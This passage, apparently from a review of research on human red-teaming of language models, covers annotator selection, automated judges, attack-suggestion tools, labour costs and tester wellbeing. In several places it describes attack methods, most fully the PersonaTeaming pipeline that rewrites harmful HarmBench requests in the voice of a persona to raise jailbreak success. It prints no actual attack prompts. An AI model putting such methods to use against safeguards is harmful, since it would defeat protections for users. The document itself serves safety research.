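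|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who rated the hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Annotators who rated the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

The paper's main text gives the outsiders' rate for the two rules combined as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Even those figures look too low, since the outsiders' rate for each rule separately is at least 40%, so the separate rates are safer to use.

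Annotators' written explanations suggest that group members and outsiders looked for different things. Group members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. They were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason not to fault the chatbot. A developer who used only group members as annotators could therefore miss some failures that outsiders would catch.

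Flagging more dialogues isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent record of which ones broke the rule. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult is aimed at have the best claim to judge it. That is a reasonable argument about whose view should count, but the 9-point difference can't show whether it is right. The study's design also allows other explanations for the difference. Only 17% of the dialogues had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between different dialogues. Matched annotators also saw a message saying their group was best placed to judge such harm, which may have made them more alert to it.

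Matching also complicates comparisons between groups. In the same exercise, the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. But each group mostly rated the dialogues about itself, so some of the difference may come from how strict the annotators were.

The researchers expected group members to be more realistic attackers because they know the insults and stereotypes that people use against them. The study didn't measure realism, and its success rates neither confirm nor refute this expectation, since an insult may closely resemble real abuse and still fail to break a chatbot. Group members got the chatbot to break a rule in 41% of attacks and outsiders in 35%. This gap could be due to chance or reflect a modest advantage, so the results don't prove that the two kinds of attacker are equally good. For now, a developer who can recruit only a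 few people from an affected group has better evidence for employing them as judges than as attackers.

### Microsoft's experience

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team up to October 2024. The team had too many products to test by hand, so it came to rely heavily on automation. Its software, PyRIT, can write variations of a prompt, run attacks and score the replies. The team concluded that people should still decide which risks to pursue, design attacks on whole systems and define kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covered.

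Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved in judging replies. First, automated judges were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team brought in experts to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate. Second, cultural knowledge matters because what counts as harmful varies with politics and language. Third, judging how a reply might affect someone takes emotional intelligence. When the team tested how chatbots respond to users who were grieving or talking about self-harm, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

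The report is a useful record of where an experienced team chose to use human labour. It can't show that the team chose well, because it doesn't count the faults that only experts recognised or compare the same operation with and without experts. The team also selected its five case studies, so cases where an expert added nothing may have been left out. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that only human operators can assess the full range of interactions with AI systems is a professional opinion.

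Microsoft also lists detecting hate speech among the simple tasks that an automated judge handles well, which fits poorly with the results from STAR. Hate speech was the only rule there on which group members and outsiders differed significantly. Both could be right if Microsoft meant open slurs, since many of the disagreements in STAR were over hints and indirect references. An automated judge that reliably detects slurs may still miss the cases for which a developer would want a member of the group.

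### Can a scoring guide replace the expert?

A developer might hope to consult experts only once, by having them write a guide to exactly what counts as a failure, which an automated judge would then apply to thousands of conversations. There is some support for this approach. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which automated judges agreed very little with human raters on mental-health conversations, and suggests that a 10-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused this. If so, more specific guidance from experts ought to help.

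In the study by Mock and colleagues, clinicians helped refine a guide with 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review. Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations, with three independent ratings for each. At least two clinicians agreed on 612 of the 658 pairs of a conversation and a criterion that they considered. The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority on 91%.

But most of those pairs tested only whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 pairs where the criterion applied and the judge had to grade the chatbot's reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the criterion was irrelevant in the other 554, a judge that always answered "doesn't apply" would also have scored about 90%. The researchers used the same 30 conversations to choose between two judges and used the clinicians' comments to revise the guide, so agreement on new conversations could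 be lower. The failure rates for all 32,555 conversations depend on this judge.

An automated judge can also misapply a clear rule. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies. One rule requires the chatbot to provide a crisis resource, such as the US helpline 988, if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. The researchers gave the rules to a judge based on Llama 3.3, an openly available model. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the judge marked 55 as still needing one. When the researchers separately asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it answered correctly for 54, so it could detect the resource but failed to apply the rule. The judge also gave the same verdicts on three repeat runs, so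 testing only for consistency would have missed the problem.

Lyu and colleagues built an alternative in which the language model answers factual questions about the conversation and an ordinary program applies the rules to the answers. This system can't report a helpline number as missing once it has found one. However, its rate of false alarms about users in crisis was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the judge, partly because it treats uncertain signs of crisis as real ones. Llama 3.3 is much older than the judge in the teenage study, and a newer model might not make the same mistake with the helpline rule.

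The two trainees didn't always agree with each other either. On 94 messages they both rated, their agreement on a similar scale was 0.59 for whether the reply needed a crisis resource and 0.50 for whether it needed a referral to a professional. An automated judge that matched one trainee exactly would often disagree with the other, so not all of the disagreement between automated judges and experts is due to errors by the software.

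The errors that automated judges still make may be concentrated in cases where expertise matters most. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), an automated judge matched an expert's rating on 77% of 30 sampled replies to teenagers' mental-health questions. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred an unstated meaning. *MHSafeEval* (2026), an automated test of counselling chatbots, similarly warns that its judges may miss subtle clinical failures.

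The chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested had a related weakness. In the chatbots' saved reasoning from the start of conversations, about 30% of the details that clinicians had flagged appeared without any indication that they were a risk. An automated judge has an advantage over those chatbots because it works from a guide to what to look for. But another language model produced the 30% figure, so the figure is open to the same doubt.

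Even a judge that applied its guide perfectly could find only the faults that the experts had included. Balazadeh and colleagues drew up their categories after the workshop, from the failures that participants had reported. A guide written beforehand might have covered wrong facts and invented references, but it could easily have omitted the case of a chatbot that recommends surgery because the prompt called it a surgeon.

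## User studies of people working with automated tools

A scoring guide lets software apply an expert's judgment without the expert present. Other tools help people while they work. Red-teaming involves choosing which risk to test, inventing a strategy, producing variants, running them, judging the replies and deciding which failures matter. Software has proved most useful for producing and running variants. People usually choose the risks and decide which failures matter, mainly because the tools' designers reserved those jobs for them. Hardly anyone has tested giving those jobs to software. Most tools split inventing strategies and judging replies between people and software, with mixed results.

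### How OpenAI divides the work

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI divides red-teaming work between its staff and outside experts. Staff first choose which risks to test, because they have seen the early test results, and the experts can narrow or widen that choice. The experts then write prompts and assess the replies, and OpenAI decides whether a reply breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

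Language models can extend the work of human testers. When testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in areas such as misleading images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system had refused or adequately rewritten each forbidden request.

Testers also discovered that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI built an automated test for the fault. The head-to-head contests scored attackers only on goals from a list, so a discovery like this would not have counted. The example shows that people can discover unexpected faults, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't give software the same chance, so it remains unclear whether software could too.

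### An early tool for testers

Designers have disagreed about how much of the testing to leave to people. In *AART* (2023), people only guide a recipe that a language model uses to generate a set of test prompts. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted testers to have more control in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). In their tool, AdaTest++, a tester describes the kind of test they want and a language model writes examples. The tester marks each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure" and files it in a tree of topics.

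Six practitioners from a technology company each spent 30 minutes using a testing tool that writes tests with a language model. Three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, and three tested a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The tool's language model wrote 64% of the tests that exposed failures in the bot and 80% of those that exposed failures in the labelling program. All six participants used the tool, so the study did not measure how many failures they would have found without it.

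Participants testing the bot began with their own experience. One wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. As the session went on, they got more ideas from the model's suggestions, which turned up odd replies to investigate. They then grouped the failures and guessed at their causes, though not always carefully. Two participants who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the sums it got right. Another was sure there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but couldn't put the suspicion into words that the model could use.

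### Students with and without help

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students on a US university course to find failures in a chatbot that recommends products, once with help and once without. Most of the students were new to red-teaming. Failures included unsafe advice, invented specifications and ignoring the shopper's budget. Each student spent 12 minutes on each version, and about half began with the unaided one.

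In the aided version, one program suggested messages, with a strategy and a reason for each. Students could send a suggestion, edit it or write their own, and they decided what to do after each reply. A second program flagged possible failures and rated their severity. A third drafted a report, which students could edit before submitting.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
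| Messages that students judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate more than tripled with help. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way.

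The main problem with this result is that the students themselves decided what counted as a success, and in the aided version they could see the software's verdict first. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts rate the conversations without knowing which version they came from. The problem could be substantial, since messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the aided version, compared with 4.4% in the unaided one. Some students said the suggestions had taught them to write better attacks, but students may also have been more inclined to see a chatbot failure after the software had flagged one. The software's own messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference between this and the students' 12.9% could be due to chance.

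The flagging program was also a poor filter. It flagged 275 of the 310 replies, but students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so fewer than one in five flags can have marked a success. Yet on the flagged replies, students recorded the same failure type as the program 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. They rated 133 replies as high or critical severity, including at least 82 from attacks they considered unsuccessful. Students may have left the program's labels in place without much thought. They may also have been rating how dangerous the topic was, since the unaided version has a similar mismatch, with 35 severe ratings and 11 successes.

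The reports give clearer evidence that students deferred to the software. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. One said that when working with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Others complained that the flagging program reported harmless replies. Students viewed the suggestions more favourably, and 24 said these had led them to attacks they might not have imagined. Ten students thought their own messages were more creative or effective.

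The results suggest that a developer should treat help with writing attacks differently from help with judging replies. A student still has to send a suggested message and see what happens, but can accept a finished verdict without judging the reply, in which case the tool may in effect make the final decision.

Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail then looked through the students' results, which a fourth program had grouped. They disagreed about which failures to put first. One chose privacy, fairness and policy failures, however rare they were. Another started with the most common type of failure, and a third considered severity before frequency. Software can sort failures by any of these rules, but someone who knows the product and the organisation has to choose the rule. The practitioners also wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix and to know whether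 the suggested strategies were up to date. One said the job had become managing "the red teaming agents".

### Rewriting a prompt as someone else

The suggestions in the student study came with a choice of strategy. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, add a persona, a short description of the person who is supposed to be asking. Their automated method works as follows:

1. A researcher selects a harmful request from HarmBench as the seed.
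2. The researcher supplies a persona, or a language model invents one to suit the seed. "Expert" personas have a profession, skills and often a motive. "Ordinary user" personas have traits such as age, religion, politics and wealth.
3. If the model invents the persona, another step scores how well it suits the seed, from 0 to 1. The program keeps the new persona if it scores at least as well as the current one.
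4. A language model rewrites the seed as that person might put it.
5. The program sends the new prompt to the target model, and an automated judge decides whether the reply is unsafe.
6. The program measures how many words the rewritten prompts have in common and subtracts the result from 1 to give a diversity score. A higher score means less overlap.

Deng and colleagues used RainbowPlus for comparison, an automated attacker that rewrites prompts according to a category of harm and a style of attack. They added personas to RainbowPlus and averaged the results over six target models.

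| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success rate per attempt | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, and inventing new ones for different seeds also kept the prompts varied. An earlier version of the work, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), tested invented experts without RainbowPlus's categories and styles. Their success rate was still about 45% higher than RainbowPlus's, so the personas themselves contributed to the improvement.

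These scores depend heavily on GPT-4o, which rewrote the prompts, judged the replies and was also one of the six targets. The diversity score compares words rather than ideas, so the same trick in a yoga instructor's vocabulary would count as new. Deng and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed because of a persona's motives and vary because of its everyday details. The table is consistent with this, but the expert and ordinary personas differ in both motives and everyday details, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

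Deng and colleagues also built an interface in which people write their own personas and edit the results. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a tool with fixed categories and styles, and 30 using personas. Everyone followed that order, so they had already practised twice before using personas, and they had three times as long to use them as they had for each earlier task. The study therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the personas helped.

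In the persona session, people who edited the software's prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and people who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With only 11 participants, this weakly suggests that editing prompts is a better use of effort than writing personas. Participants valued the suggestions mostly for helping them avoid repetitive thinking. One compared using them to brainstorming cocktail ideas with an AI, with no obligation to follow the recipe. Many complained that the software's prompts didn't reflect what a persona would want. A journalist, for example, might want to expose wrongdoing or protect a source, but the prompts for that persona tended to be generic rewordings.

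### Can a persona replace a person?

Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, so the personas had an unusually good chance of resembling real people. All the participants were surprised by the prompts the software generated. One said that some were "not necessarily things I would do or say", though plausible and useful for attacks. Another described a product designer, and the software produced a request for help with a speech against the needs of disabled people, although the description included no such motive.

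If a persona based on someone's own description doesn't speak like that person, a list of demographic traits is unlikely to do better. One participant thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues agree that personas can be stereotypical and say they don't replace people with first-hand experience. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that someone from the community review each persona or help write it.

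Neither version of the study compares a persona's prompts with those of people who have the same background. A simple test would be to give the same seeds to real stay-at-home parents and to the persona, then compare the faults each exposed. Even a good result would cover only the writing of attacks, and people can also judge replies. In STAR, group members and outsiders differed most clearly in how they judged replies, but the persona method leaves that step to GPT-4o without a persona.

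### Do suggestions lead everyone to the same ideas?

A tool could help each tester find more failures while making the team's ideas less varied overall. None of these studies has measured this effect, which would require comparing the range of ideas from teams with and without the tool, at the same number of attempts. Park and colleagues leave the question to future work, but their data offer some clues.

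With help, students each tried about a third more strategies, but they also sent 25% more messages, which could account for much of the difference. As a group, they used every strategy on the researchers' list with or without help, but help spread their attempts more evenly. The median number of students who tried a given strategy rose from 10 to 21.5, and the strategies that almost nobody had tried without help got more use.

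That is mildly reassuring, but the suggestion program used the same list of strategies that the researchers used to measure variety. It could score well by covering the whole list, even if it gave many students similar messages for each strategy. Six students said they felt drawn to the program's ideas. One began writing messages in "a similar style", and another wondered whether seeing examples early had constrained their thinking. One of the practitioners worried that generated prompts would "converge upon averages".

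The AdaTest++ study suggests the opposite, since participants created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped. But only three people worked on each system, which left little opportunity for overlap, and the study had no unaided group.

People can also copy one another without a language model. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students looked for harmful stereotypes in an image generator's output. They could view examples from earlier expert tests and see which topics others had reported. Students who viewed more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but the heaviest users of the examples often submitted direct variations on them. One student saw a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles and then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

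The designers had tried to prevent this. Their system favoured examples on topics a student hadn't yet reported, and it marked topics the group had neglected. Twelve students said that seeing others' topics had encouraged them to try less explored ones, and one of them chose disability as a topic for that reason. Even so, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. The study had no comparison group working without examples, so it can't show whether the students would have concentrated on race and gender anyway.

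A tool's suggestions may also become less varied during its training, before testers see them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) aims to reproduce an experiment by Bullwinkel and others in which an attacking model's messages grew less varied as it trained against a defending model. Testers who all used such a model would be choosing from the same shrinking set of suggestions.

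## Time records and interviews on labour cost and strain

Tools that suggest attacks are meant to save testers' time as well as give them new ideas. How much time they can save depends on how testers spend it, and few organisers publish records of this. The most useful record comes from STAR, the Google DeepMind exercise with 8,360 dialogues. Weidinger and colleagues report 1,614 hours of red-teaming and 1,622 hours of annotation, so deciding whether the attacks had worked took about as long as making them.

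### The price of a confirmed failure

On average, each dialogue took 11.6 minutes of red-teaming and another 11.6 minutes of rating, or 23.2 minutes in all. Weidinger and colleagues say only that participants earned at least the living wage for their area. At an assumed $20 an hour, each dialogue would have cost $7.74 and the whole exercise about $64,700.

Many dialogues contain no failure, and the developer pays for those too. The labour cost of each confirmed failure is

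*w* × (*a* + *r*) ÷ *y*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *a* and *r* are the hours of attacking and rating per dialogue, and *y* is the yield, the share of dialogues with a confirmed failure. With an assumed yield of 40%, each failure cost about $19. That yield is on the optimistic side, since STAR's attacks on demographic groups came near it only when a breach of any rule counted. At 26%, the lower of the two rates for breaking the assigned rule, the cost rises to $30. If half the failures repeat others, each distinct one costs twice as much.

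Testers' wages vary far more than their yields. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, collects some of the few public figures. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour. OpenAI reportedly paid about $100 an hour to 50 experts who each tested GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours, which implies a total of $50,000 to $200,000. Security specialists can cost more, and those in Feffer and colleagues' collection earned $200 an hour.

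Software could make the attacks while people still rated every dialogue. If the software cost nothing to run, this would halve the cost per dialogue, to $3.88. But if it succeeded in only 5% of dialogues, annotators would have to read 20 dialogues to confirm one failure, at a cost of $78. On these assumptions, the software would need to succeed in at least 20% of dialogues to match the cost per failure of human attackers who succeed in 40%.

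| Who attacks and who rates | Assumed yield | Cost per dialogue | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at $20 an hour do both | 40% | $7.74 | $19 |
| People at $20 an hour do both | 26% | $7.74 | $30 |
| People at $20 attack, experts at $100 rate | 40% | $23.26 | $58 |
| Experts at $100 do both | 40% | $38.71 | $97 |
| Free software attacks, people at $20 rate | 40% | $3.88 | $10 |
| Free software attacks, people at $20 rate | 5% | $3.88 | $78 |

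All the rows use STAR's times, but people would rate a single reply faster than a 16-turn dialogue. A developer could also have an automated judge discard the dialogues in which the chatbot plainly refused. That would save a lot of reading, but someone would still have to check a sample of the discarded dialogues to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

The time spent on rating would be hard to reduce. Two people rated every STAR dialogue, and each rating took less than six minutes on average, including a written explanation. Using one annotator instead of two would have cut the total cost by up to a quarter, but the annotators disagreed so often that many verdicts would then have depended on who read the dialogue.

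### Preparation and repeat rounds

STAR's hours cover only the participants' work, not the time spent writing instructions, recruiting people and analysing the results. Ofcom estimates the cost of such tasks for a hypothetical case in which a social media service used mostly by children tests whether a chatbot it wants to add will produce content that promotes eating disorders. The exercise takes 12 people a total of 143 working days.

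| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

The hypothetical service already uses a language model to turn the team's handwritten prompts into 10,000 variations, and classifiers to check the replies for harmful text and images. Even with this automation, work other than running the attacks takes 88 of the 143 days. These figures are Ofcom's estimates, not measurements, and cover only one type of harm. Ofcom assumes that the service has never done this before and expects later exercises to cost less. It excludes computing costs, which it considers minor for most services, and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds.

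Recruitment can be slow when the work calls for particular people. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned. The KAIST study of stereotypes about provincial universities attracted 117 people and ended up with 20 participants. Experienced testers may also be scarce. More than half of the 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, all involved in or close to red-teaming in China, had less than a year's experience of it. That may only reflect how new the job is, but employers still can't count on hiring people who already know the work.

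A developer also has to repeat much of the work. Ofcom recommends a new round after every major change to a model, including rounds before and after the developer adds safeguards. Three rounds the size of STAR would cost about $194,000 in wages at $20 an hour. Reusing the first round's attacks would save the red-teaming hours, but people would still have to rate the new model's answers, at about $32,400 a round. Recordings and videos take longer to review than text, so testing a chatbot that produces them would cost more.

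Developers do not repair every fault they pay testers to find. One expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to act on a fault that appears only after a very long exchange, such as more than 20 turns, because ordinary users rarely talk to a chatbot for that long. The cost per *repaired* fault is therefore higher than any figure in the first table, but no company has published enough data to calculate it.

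### Bounties and the judges' weekend

Organisers can pay for results instead of time by offering bounties. This makes the cost of attacking predictable, but someone still has to decide which results earn a bounty. In August 2024, 495 people took part in the second Generative Red Team event at DEF CON. They tested only OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI, whereas the previous year's contest had included eight models. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer, an average of $37 per report.

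The bounties don't include the judges' time. CSET (2024) describes a team that worked nonstop all weekend and evaluated every report by hand. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), co-written by some of those judges, compares each decision to a small peer review, though the judges sent most reports back after a quick first check. The paper doesn't give the hours spent judging, but that time could easily have cost more than the bounties. At an assumed one hour per report and $100 an hour, it would have cost $20,000.

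Judging was difficult partly because participants had to show that OLMo regularly departed from its model card, the document that describes how it should behave. A single bad reply wasn't enough, because a language model's answers vary from one try to the next. Many security specialists arrived expecting to submit one striking jailbreak. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic fault. They then received so many jailbreaks that by the evening they had stopped paying $50 for them.

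One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic faults and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. The judges were in effect training participants as well as assessing them. McGregor and colleagues describe running a help desk for people who didn't know what a good report looked like, and think better instructions beforehand would have prevented much of this work.

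Some of the judging required specialist knowledge. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up, and that its model card could be read as approving this use. The judges, who could consult legal experts, changed the card to rule out legal advice. While working through reports, they also discovered that the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended, a mistake that a count of successful attacks wouldn't have revealed.

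McGregor and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the load. A reputation system could screen out people whose past reports were poor. This would have helped at the event, where some participants made claims that their own data contradicted. They expect the greatest improvement from letting participants label each reply themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. The automated scoring tools at the event caused confusion that outweighed their benefits. CSET sees a clearer role for software in the tedious job of sending the same prompt many times to measure how often it causes a failure.

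### How the work affects testers

There is much less evidence on strain than on hours. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that researchers have done little empirical work on red-teaming's psychological effects. One obstacle is that companies keep the work confidential, and academic teams usually do the same until they publish. Researchers therefore have few chances to watch it, which is why *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on interviews with 22 practitioners.

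The most detailed study is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators, who decide what may stay on a platform, or data labellers, who sort material for training AI. Only four of the nine red-teamers surveyed, and one of the seven interviewed, had no other duties. Symptoms that red-teamers reported may therefore come from other parts of their jobs.

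The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content and an hour and a half at a stretch, whereas 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Despite their shorter hours, eight of the nine had worked with hate speech, self-harm and misinformation.

Some individual accounts in the survey are more alarming than its averages, so a manager who looked only at the averages would miss them. Across all 67 respondents, sleep quality averaged 3.5 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent longer with harmful content slept somewhat worse, with a correlation of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours in a day, though a survey like this can't show that the content caused the poor sleep. One respondent described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money", and another could no longer watch programmes in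 which children were in danger.

Red-teamers ask for the harmful content themselves, a source of distress that moderators mostly don't have. Zhang, Amores and colleagues found that the better people were at this, the worse they could feel about themselves. The researchers call this kind of distress moral injury, the guilt or shame of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk. Another liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". That is one person's remark, but it suggests that using software to write the attacks might relieve some of the guilt, even if a person still reads the replies.

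To explain this, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that playing a malicious person is more harmful than observing one, and they compare red-teamers with actors, therapists and conflict photographers. Their closest experimental evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, but less strongly when the learner communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The experiment makes it plausible that red-teaming is stressful at the time, but it isn't evidence of lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues also cite soldiers who have killed and slaughterhouse workers, but those comparisons are much weaker because the people and animals they harmed were real.

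The KAIST study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it measured people before and after they red-teamed. Its 20 participants completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and feelings about their group. They experienced psychological strain, including stress and negative thoughts about being a provincial graduate. They also felt more capable and powerful, because they saw themselves as protecting others from the same stereotypes, but this benefit may not cancel out the strain.

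Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that the task might harm them, so an exercise without such screening could do more harm. But all 20 participants did the red-teaming, and without a comparison group its effects are hard to separate from those of spending two hours thinking about a painful subject. The sessions lasted 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38, or $15 to $19 an hour. The study did not measure the effects of doing this work every week for a year.

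### Contracts, support and safeguards

All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee found the sessions useless because the employer didn't allow them to discuss problems outside work. Another valued group therapy because colleagues turned out to have had the same experiences. But the researchers recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and nearly everyone in the survey had a full-time job or contract, so the survey probably missed the people with the least support.

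Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, describe a wider workforce that includes contractors at outsourcing firms, gig workers paid per task and unpaid volunteers. These workers may not have an employer who provides mental healthcare. Pendse and colleagues add that confidentiality rules can stop red-teamers from discussing their findings, so they get little recognition for them.

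Research on the contracts mostly concerns moderators. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) found short rolling contracts, probation periods of up to six months and workers who had never received a copy of their contract. The outsourcing firm Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. Workers felt unable to complain because their employer could let the contract lapse. These findings are not direct evidence about red-teamers, but they show what can happen in the outsourcing industry, from which AI companies also hire red-teamers. A worker on a one-week contract is unlikely to refuse a distressing assignment, even if official policy allows it.

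Organisers already know of many ways to protect testers. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes warning crowdworkers about the content, letting reviewers preview a conversation and skip it, encouraging breaks and paying for time so that nobody had a quota to meet. Pendse and colleagues report that its crowdworkers felt positively about the task. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues also gave testers time to rest and the option to withdraw. Snap, which hired outside hackers to test its image tools, used a platform that blurred explicit pictures until the tester chose to see them. None of these exercises compared testers with and without the safeguards, so it isn't clear which ones work.

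Some of these measures cost money, because workers who take paid breaks or skip conversations get less done. The measures may also improve the results. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, and one moderator in the AURA study worried that becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud their judgment. STAR's raters averaged less than six hours each, so few can have come near 20 hours. Hiring fewer people for longer would save on recruitment but increase the risk that tired testers miss failures.

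### Automation and the work that remains

The boldest claim about saving time is in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), which says that "weeks compress to hours" with the software it describes. All three authors work at Dreadnode, the firm that runs the Crucible platform, which has an interest in promoting the tool. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them, scores the replies and drafts a report. In a case study of one model, Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded and nobody had to write any code.

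The weeks in this claim are mainly time that specialists spend assembling attacks and scoring programs. An agent plausibly does this much faster, which would save time for a team that now does it by hand. It would have made little difference to STAR, whose participants spent half their time typing their own messages and the other half rating. In Ofcom's hypothetical case, eliminating the 55 days of running attacks would reduce the total by 38%. Dreadnode's agent also sorts and reports its findings, which could save some of the 45 days for analysis and writing, but only if the developer accepts its verdicts without much checking.

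Faster attacks can also produce more dialogues to read. At STAR's pace, rating 10,000 dialogues would take about 1,940 hours, nearly a year's work for one person. Rating a random sample of 500 would take 97 hours and give a good estimate of the failure rate, but would leave most of the failures unread. That may be enough for a developer comparing two versions of a model, but not for one looking for a rare fault that could seriously hurt someone.

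Relying on classifiers alone to review content also has risks. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. In a separate Ofcom study, a popular hate-speech detector misclassified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. Current language models are probably much more accurate than those tools, but a developer who relies on one still needs people to measure its errors on the harms being tested.

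Zhang, Suh and colleagues draw a warning for red-teaming from content moderation, which platforms automated partly to cut costs and partly to spare workers. They say the early systems may have made conditions worse. Employers expected moderators to keep up with the faster flow without more support, and software that wrongly flagged harmless posts gave them more to review. The essay has no new data on red-teamers, so it can't show that the same thing is happening to them. But if software writes the attacks and discards the easy cases, people may be left reading one disturbing or doubtful reply after another.

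They would rather use automation to help people do the job better. For instance, software could prepare new testers with gradually more severe examples, write variations on an expert's prompts, or redraw a disturbing photograph so that a tester can judge it without seeing every detail. Such tools might reduce strain and still save some time, but to find out, a developer would have to measure testers' wellbeing as well as their hours.

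## Experiments and reviews on why results are hard to compare

The cost of a confirmed failure depends on how many dialogues contain one, and a developer planning an exercise can rarely take that figure from someone else's. Two teams can test the same chatbot for the same kind of harm and report very different success rates because they had different goals, instructions, testers, time limits, access or judges. Researchers have documented all of these differences but tested few of them experimentally, and the largest experiment used language models in place of human testers.

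### Exercises with different goals

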